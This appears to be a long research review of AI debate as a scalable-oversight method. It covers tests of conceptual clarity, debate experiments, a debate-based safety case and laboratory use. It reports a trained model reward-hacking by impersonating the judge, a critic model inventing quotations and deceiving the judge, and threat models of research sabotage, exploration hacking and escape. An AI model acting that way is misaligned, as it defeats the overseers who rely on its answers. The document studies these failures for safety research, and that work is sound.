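A commenter proposed a stricter check, arguing that someone who has fully deconfused a concept should be able to write it down formally, or even write a computer program that has the property in question. The program may be useless, because its purpose is to test whether the author understands the concept as well as they think. Shimi agreed that complete deconfusion would make this possible, but said that partial clarity is often useful without it.

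Writing a program exposes vagueness, but it doesn't show that the program captures the right idea. The essay *confusion isn't going away* suggests that a mind built with a clear structure that allowed only one kind of confusion would probably end up thinking confusedly in other ways inside that structure. Another check, which doesn't require a program, would be to ask two people who have never met a definition's author to apply it to the same twenty cases. If they often disagree, the concept isn't clear enough to pass on, even if it seems clear to its author.

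### Five tests

These arguments suggest five things to look for when somebody claims that research has clarified a problem.

1. Somebody gave up a belief that they had stated beforehand. A written belief protects against hindsight, and it also identifies the fault that the research removed, as Laudan's approach requires.
2. The work could have come out otherwise. Popper's test applies to a proof as well as to an experiment, if the researchers didn't know in advance whether the statement they were trying to prove was true.
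3. Opponents of the scheme use the result. They have no reason to share its supporters' enthusiasm, so a small group can't pass this test by agreeing with itself.
4. Somebody made a different decision because of it. This keeps Shimi's demand for a use but excludes private satisfaction.
5. A new prediction followed. It should concern cases that the research didn't start from, as Lakatos wanted, and a fruitful concept makes such predictions easier to state.

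None of these five tests requires training a model with debate or amplification. A result doesn't have to pass all of them, but one that passes none has little support beyond its authors' feeling that they understand something.

### The tests applied to two cases

Experiments with human debaters turned up obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. The concept of ascription universality, which describes a supervisor who would gain nothing from learning a model's beliefs, came from an attempt at definition.

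| Test | Obfuscated arguments | Ascription universality |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief given up | Yes | At most a minor one |
| Could have come out otherwise | Yes | Not the definition itself |
| Opponents use it | Only in part | Little sign of it |
| Decision changed | Yes, within debate research | Unclear |
| New prediction | Yes, but it needs testing | No |

Barnes and Christiano wrote that their earlier hope for debate had been too optimistic. *Towards formalizing universality*, where Christiano set out the definition, contains no comparable reversal. The nearest thing is a correction to the ordinary idea that a supervisor is better informed than a model if the supervisor's beliefs are more accurate about everything. Christiano points out that nobody could meet this standard, because learning a true fact will almost certainly move a person's beliefs in the wrong direction on some questions.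 For example, a person who sees dark clouds should raise their estimate of the chance of rain, and will be further from the truth if the day stays dry. The point is correct and worth making, but it isn't clear that anyone had firmly believed the opposite.

The debate experiments could have gone differently, because honest debaters might have learned to find the hidden flaws, just as they learned to deal with earlier tricks once the rules changed. The test was weaker than Einstein's, though, because the team set no threshold in advance for giving up its hope and relied heavily on its own experience of the debates. Li and colleagues later proved that no protocol of the same kind can do much better on fragile arguments, but somebody might instead have found one that did.

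It is harder to say what could have gone wrong with universality. Christiano replaced accuracy with trust. Suppose a supervisor thinks a bridge can carry 30 tons and a model thinks it can carry 50. The supervisor's beliefs "dominate" the model's, from your point of view, if you would still expect the answer to be about 30 after hearing both figures, and if the same is true for every other quantity and nearly anything else you might learn about the two sets of beliefs. In Christiano's notation,

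𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

where X is the quantity, 𝔼 stands for your expectations, 𝔼¹ for the supervisor's, and Φ for what you have learned about the beliefs of the supervisor and the model. A universal supervisor dominates every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably attribute to the model.

This condition is about what you expect, so a universal supervisor could still be deceived by a model later. You would have been wrong to trust the supervisor, but it would still have met the definition. Christiano accepts this. He argues that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, so a technique that removes those reasons has addressed the problem, even though something bad may still happen. Whether a supervisor is universal also depends on whose expectations are used. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless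 he believes that she knows everything he knows.

He also acknowledges that the word "reasonably" is the biggest source of informality in the definition. One could infer a chess program's beliefs by assuming that it is trying to win, or by assuming that it is trying to play like a person, and he wants the supervisor to compete with both. He has examples of acceptable methods but no rule for identifying others, so two careful readers could apply the definition to the same supervisor and disagree. One early reader was confused by the first description of the idea, and could guess which system was supposed to be better informed but not what it was being compared with.

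Claims that use the definition can still be wrong. Christiano sketched how HCH might match a model that has learned hidden axioms. The people in the tree would work out how well the axioms explain the training data, conclude that they are probably true, and then follow the same deductions. If the model instead simulates a room atom by atom, the people would also have to work out which atoms make up Alice. He hoped they could do this by searching for rules that link atoms to people and checking which ones explained other known facts. Someone might show that this is impossible, but only by argument, because nobody can run HCH.

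Neither case has much support from opponents. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method for checking a single AI shows that people who aren't using debate can use what was learned from it. It would be stronger evidence if a critic such as Yudkowsky or Wentworth relied on the result when judging some other scheme. Readers outside Christiano's circle have said less about universality, and even one sympathetic reader thought it contributed more by posing the right question than by partly answering it.

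Debate researchers designed later protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, so the finding changed decisions at least within their field. This is a weak test, and passing it doesn't show that the finding influenced people who train or evaluate models in other ways. The influence of universality is harder to trace. ARC later studied the closely related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but it might have done so without the definition of universality.

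The analysis of obfuscated arguments also leads to a risky prediction. If a single error can overturn a conclusion and neither debater can find it, then longer debates shouldn't help the honest side much. Researchers could take questions with known answers, sort the arguments by how many errors each can survive, and count how often honest debaters win. Before the debates, they would have to test separately whether these debaters can find planted errors. Otherwise, whenever the honest side won with a fragile argument, a defender of the analysis could say that the debaters must have been able to find the flaw. Popper called this kind of rescue a "conventionalist stratagem" and thought it saved a theory only by making it less scientific. Universality doesn't yet lead to such a prediction, because it doesn't specify how a supervisor that meets the condition would perform.

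By these tests, the finding about obfuscated arguments is a clarification, and universality is still an unfinished attempt at one. Christiano would probably accept that description, since he called his definition preliminary and gave it an awkward name partly to save the simpler name for a better one. He also suspected that a better definition would have to explain what makes a belief justified, a question on which philosophers have long worked without making the kind of progress he needs. Lakatos advised treating young programmes leniently, and that applies here, but defenders of amplification shouldn't yet list universality among the confusions it has cleared up.

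### Where the tests can mislead

Logical induction, Soares's favorite success, would do badly on several of these tests. It filled a gap, so nobody had a definite theory to give up, and Soares himself says that machine learning researchers don't use it and aren't supposed to. It would pass the second test, because it could have turned out that no algorithm met the standard. Either logical induction clarified less than he believes, or the tests are too strict about the first theory of a subject. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because a test based on whether people abandoned a belief will miss research that gives them their first coherent one.

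That test also favors careless optimists. Researchers who start with an extravagant hope will almost certainly abandon it and can then report progress, while more cautious colleagues have no such hope to give up. It would help to ask whether informed people outside the project had shared the hope.

Opponents accept negative results more readily than positive ones. A critic of debate will gladly cite a proof that it fails on fragile arguments but may ignore an equally sound proof that it works on stable ones. If defenders counted only the results that critics use, they would have a list of debate's failures. This also makes the comparison with universality a little unfair, since Christiano was trying to describe what success would look like.

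Changed decisions can mislead even more. If Ngo is right, debate and amplification gave safety researchers a reason to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback but had little to do with the engineering. The theory would easily pass the fourth test, but only because people found it persuasive. A changed decision counts as deconfusion only if it depended on what the theory got right. One way to check is to ask whether the same people would have decided differently if the main result had gone the other way.

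A successful prediction may not carry over to the systems that matter. Even if today's models win honestly whenever their arguments are stable, much more capable models might learn to make fragile arguments look stable, and no experiment on the weaker models would have ruled that out. Demski and Turner disagreed on this point, and passing the fifth test doesn't settle it.

There is also no single way to measure confusion. According to *confusion isn't going away*, people become less confused about any particular question over time, but their interests grow with their understanding, and they are drawn to whatever still confuses them. A good project may therefore leave its researchers with more open questions than they had at the start. The designers of debate, for example, had one large hope in 2018, and by 2026 they had separate questions about stable arguments, undetected flaws and human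 error. Judged by the number of open questions, they had gone backward, but they can now say when a judge can trust an argument after checking a small part of it, which is progress by another measure.

Applying the tests to finished research is also a problem, because anyone who already knows which results people admire can choose tests that those results will pass. Researchers were citing obfuscated arguments as a success of this kind long before anyone listed such tests. It is fairer to test work in progress. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments from scientific evidence are mostly stable. They could state now what share of a random sample of such arguments would have to be fragile for them to abandon that hope.

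## Whether the clarifications changed experiments, safety arguments or laboratory practice

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had published their finding that a debater can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. There is good evidence that this finding affected later arguments that debate makes an AI system safe. There is little evidence that it led experimenters to look for debaters winning this way, and almost none that it changed how laboratories supervise their models.

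### Debates about hidden stories

Most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take up to 45 minutes to read. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

Quanta Magazine describes a discouraging first experiment in 2022, in which people who read arguments for the competing answers did no better on a hard test than people who read none. Researchers at New York University had more success in 2023, when members of the university's debate team took part for several months. Bowman (2023) reported in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the judges eventually chose the right answer about 84% of the time. This was about ten percentage points better than with consultancy, the usual baseline, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may have instructions to defend the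 wrong answer. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. But in 6–7% of debates the judge was confident and wrong, which worried Bowman given the amount of careful training.

In a 2024 study from Anthropic, a language model judging debates about stories it could not see was right 76% of the time, and 54% of the time without a debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then showed for the first time, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training models to win such debates could make a judge more accurate.

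Debate outperforms consultancy partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a persuasive one can make the judge less accurate, and adding a second adviser can help even if that adviser contributes little.

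These experiments tested whether an opponent helps a judge who is missing some facts. They did not test the more ambitious hope from 2018, that a judge could rely on an argument too long for anyone to read. A debater who has read the story can often settle a dispute with one quotation. Bowman acknowledged this limit, saying that his method doesn't work if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a human judge. He thought researchers still had theoretical problems to solve before they could attempt such cases. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debaters have to be better than the judge in some way, and that in these tests they were better only in what they knew.

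### When the judge can see everything

Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, which Collman and Shah argued about, also covered tasks where the judge had all the information but was a weaker model. Quanta Magazine reported that debate always improved accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results more cautiously, saying that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

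*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate has this effect. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge on how well it recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

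Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The judges that improved did so mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. In their pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Adding further rounds of argument after a single critique made no measurable difference.

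Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. They also say that their protocol differs from the theoretical protocols, which deal with obfuscated arguments and unequal computing power. Their result answers the more basic question of whether a critic can give the judge useful information.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific question on the same topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

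The results for language model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit for people carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test doesn't support the claim (p = 1.0).

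Theorists had recently shown that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic mistakes, and had suggested that a diverse jury might help. Carro and colleagues tested this idea in one part of their study by combining judges in several ways. With a weighted vote, groups of people improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining language models helped significantly. Discussion among similar models could do harm, because a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

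The test was easier than the situation the theorists had in mind, because the debaters didn't know what the judges believed and hadn't been trained to exploit those beliefs. As evidence about the theory, an earlier study with human judges has the same limitation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. This is encouraging about people's biases, but the judges didn't have to follow a long argument.

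### Training with an opponent

Few researchers had used debate for training before 2026, partly because it is expensive. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, therefore simulated training by generating many answers and choosing those the judge rated highest. For each question it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. The group detected no further gain from choosing the most effective critiques, but its main experiments used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small one.

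In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, another copy, Bob, criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. This verdict was the only reward for solving the problem. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

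Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob in the game, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a laboratory training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop.

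Bob's behavior was less reassuring. In early runs it overwhelmed the judge with long critiques and won almost every time, until the team penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 150 or fewer words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will fool the judge unless something restrains it. They cite a similar experiment by another team, in which Alice's accuracy improved even though the critic had learned to deceive the judge with baseless objections.

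In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as Alice becomes more accurate, since only her first answer matters after training. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that his tricks don't inspire confidence, and that a word limit may keep him from explaining a subtle error.

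This experiment tests the central idea from 2018, that an opponent makes lying harder to reward, and supports it for one kind of mathematics problem. It uses almost none of the theory developed since then. Alice doesn't break her claims into parts, nobody cross-examines her, and Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who helped design both doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, was one of the researchers, so it is hard to argue that they were unaware of the theory. They may have had good reason to begin with a simple game.

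### Why such experiments can miss an obfuscated argument

In a 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, a researcher on the UK side told Barnes that experiments since hers had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, so too few experimenters had looked into the details of the problem. Barnes agreed. She wanted informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. Most experimenters instead ask whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

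A made-up example shows how severe this trade-off is. Suppose judges are right in 80% of ordinary debates, and in 75% when the dishonest side has enough time and skill to build obfuscated arguments. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,100 debates of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few could run that many debates if an expert had to spend days on each argument. If they give the expert ten minutes instead, the obfuscated arguments may never appear.

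Barnes's standard would also change how people read the results so far. In the New York University experiment, debate comfortably beat consultancy, but judges were still confidently wrong in about one of every fifteen debates. Debate also beat consultancy in Carro and colleagues' main experiment, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Anyone who has to rely on the answer would count both results as failures.

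The UK researchers accepted much of this. Irving had recently made the same point about high standards to Jacob Pfau, a colleague on the debate work. One suggestion from the discussion was a debate about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Experts often know such things but can't give several independent reasons for them, so the debate would test whether their knowledge fits into stable arguments.

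UK AISI has since invited outside researchers to build a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments. It also wants new studies with human debaters, starting with small trials to get the design right, and cites the flaws Barnes found as the reason. These invitations show that the 2020 finding influenced what the institute wants to know. None of the 2026 experiments described here sorts arguments by how many errors they can survive, as a test of the theory would require. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in games that split a problem into simpler claims, where the question of how many errors an argument can survive could come up.

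### A safety case built on debate

The theory had a clearer effect on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which the UK institute published. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. The safety case is meant to show that the system won't sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The system works in a data center with no outside connection. It has about 12 hours to do what would take people one or two weeks, then it delivers a paper and the developers reset everything. The developers train the system through debate and continue the training while it works.

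Buhl and colleagues say the developers would have to defend four claims.

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while it works.
4. In this job, rare errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Most of the earlier theory is relevant to the second claim. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers of an imaginary computation. This computation writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every branch, so, like HCH, it is far too large to run. The developers must prove that debate would nearly always reach the same answers as this computation, and also argue that those answers are true.

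Obfuscated arguments could invalidate the proof, because debate might then accept an answer that the full computation would reject. Buhl and colleagues cite Barnes's work on this problem and rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent it, which requires them to assume stability as well. They weren't sure how to support that assumption, so they left the box for its evidence blank. If the assumption often fails, the system could be safe but useless for much of the research its developers want.

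Two other objections in the sketch come from the same line of work. Debate could miss answers that the system knows only through rules of thumb, and a researcher's sense of which experiment to try next may be knowledge of this kind. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Barnes's team had used cross-examination to stop this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, so the sketch lists the trick as an open problem. Someone who knew only the newer theorem might have missed this problem.

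The fourth claim uses an idea Christiano published in 2021 under the name low-stakes alignment. A job is low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much harm before the developers retrain the system. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad. An average run then contains ten bad actions, which is tolerable if effective sabotage takes at least a hundred. But a system might deliberately concentrate its bad actions in one run in a hundred. Frequent retraining and a separate debate about each finished paper are meant to make this harder, but the argument does not extend to jobs in which a single action could be catastrophic.

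The largest gap is in the first claim, which could fail through exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues require a guarantee that the system isn't leaving highly rewarded strategies untried, and they say nobody yet knows how to provide one. The DeepMind experiment offers a little related evidence. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found that both had more or less stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. This suggests that training had stabilised, but the players could have settled on a poor strategy because they never tried a better one.

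Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques." They also say that writing it clarified their thinking and formed the basis for the alignment part of their institute's research agenda. Much of the argument could apply without debate. They expect its structure to carry over to better oversight methods, and any developer who trains a system by reward has to ask whether it explored enough and how much damage its remaining errors could do.

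Specialists in other kinds of safety might object to the exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power without enough of the practice behind it. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas many AI safety cases are justifications that developers would write once the system exists. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it specifies how to train the system and keep supervising it. But it covers only research sabotage in detail, leaving the risks of malicious code and of the system escaping for later.

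### What laboratories use

So far, the assumption that debate and amplification are never deployed holds only in part. According to the comprehension-audits paper, nobody had documented a leading laboratory using either in production by October 2026. DeepMind's training runs were for research and used mathematics problems with known answers. But its researchers plan to extend them to tasks without clear answers, and expect today's models to provide rewards for training the next generation.

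The lack of documented use is weak evidence that nobody is using debate, because users couldn't tell a model trained with debate from an ordinary chatbot. Companies also keep much of their training secret. Even the DeepMind paper, which describes its debate rules in detail, calls its training algorithm and its mathematics problems proprietary.

Methods closely related to debate have gone further toward use in laboratories. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs and wrote critiques that would have caught them, then compared the model's critiques to see which ones found the bug. OpenAI reported that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The Decoder reported in *CriticGPT* that the company also planned to use such critics in its training on human feedback.

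By late 2025 OpenAI was using an AI code reviewer in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a response to AI systems producing more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said that the reviewer examines every change staff propose to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. It does much better when it can look through the whole codebase than when it sees only the changed lines. Trębacz describes the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice" and warns that developers may come to rely on it too much, a practical version of Collman's worry about false reassurance.

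The reviewer resembles Bob in a debate with a single critique. The same model, Codex, writes code and reviews it, and a person can consider its objections before accepting the change. Unlike the debaters in Irving and colleagues' proposal, the writer and the reviewer don't compete for a judge's verdict. Sam Arnesen, who had earlier trained models to win debates, worked on the reviewer, so experience with debate may have contributed to it, but his involvement doesn't show that a particular theoretical insight shaped the product.

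Laboratories also use AI judges without critics. Elasky and colleagues note that developers rely heavily on ratings from people or language models when they train systems for tasks such as creative writing. DeepMind's Alice learned to impersonate the judge in roughly this setup. If debate enters production, it will probably begin as an extra critic in this kind of training, and it may not use the halving arguments that excited theorists.

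### What would show that a decision changed

The best evidence that a clarification changed a decision would be a record of what people planned before, which result changed their minds and what they did instead. Using an idea that resembles debate doesn't meet this standard. For instance, OpenAI's reviewer checks every proposed change. That practice follows from the theory of fragile arguments, because one bad line can break a program, but any company would want every change checked if checking took little time or money.

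The best documented changes are in the research itself. They include the new protocols and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which needed both a proof that debate avoids obfuscated arguments and an assumption of stability. If the 2020 experiments had shown that honest debaters can always find the flaw, the sketch could have left both out, and the UK institute would have had no reason to request questions that provoke obfuscated arguments. The clarifications affected how researchers spent their time, although people committed to debate made nearly all of these decisions.

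Of the experiments, the jury test by Carro and colleagues is most clearly connected to a theoretical result, which concerned human error rather than obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind team could have run much the same training experiment without the theoretical work done since 2018.

For laboratories, convincing evidence might be a report that a company had planned to accept long AI-written safety analyses after checking a sample of the steps, but now requires either a complete check or proof that a few errors couldn't change the conclusion. An internal rule against using AI critics whose judgment is no better than the judge's would similarly show the influence of the 2026 experiments. No public document described here records either kind of decision.
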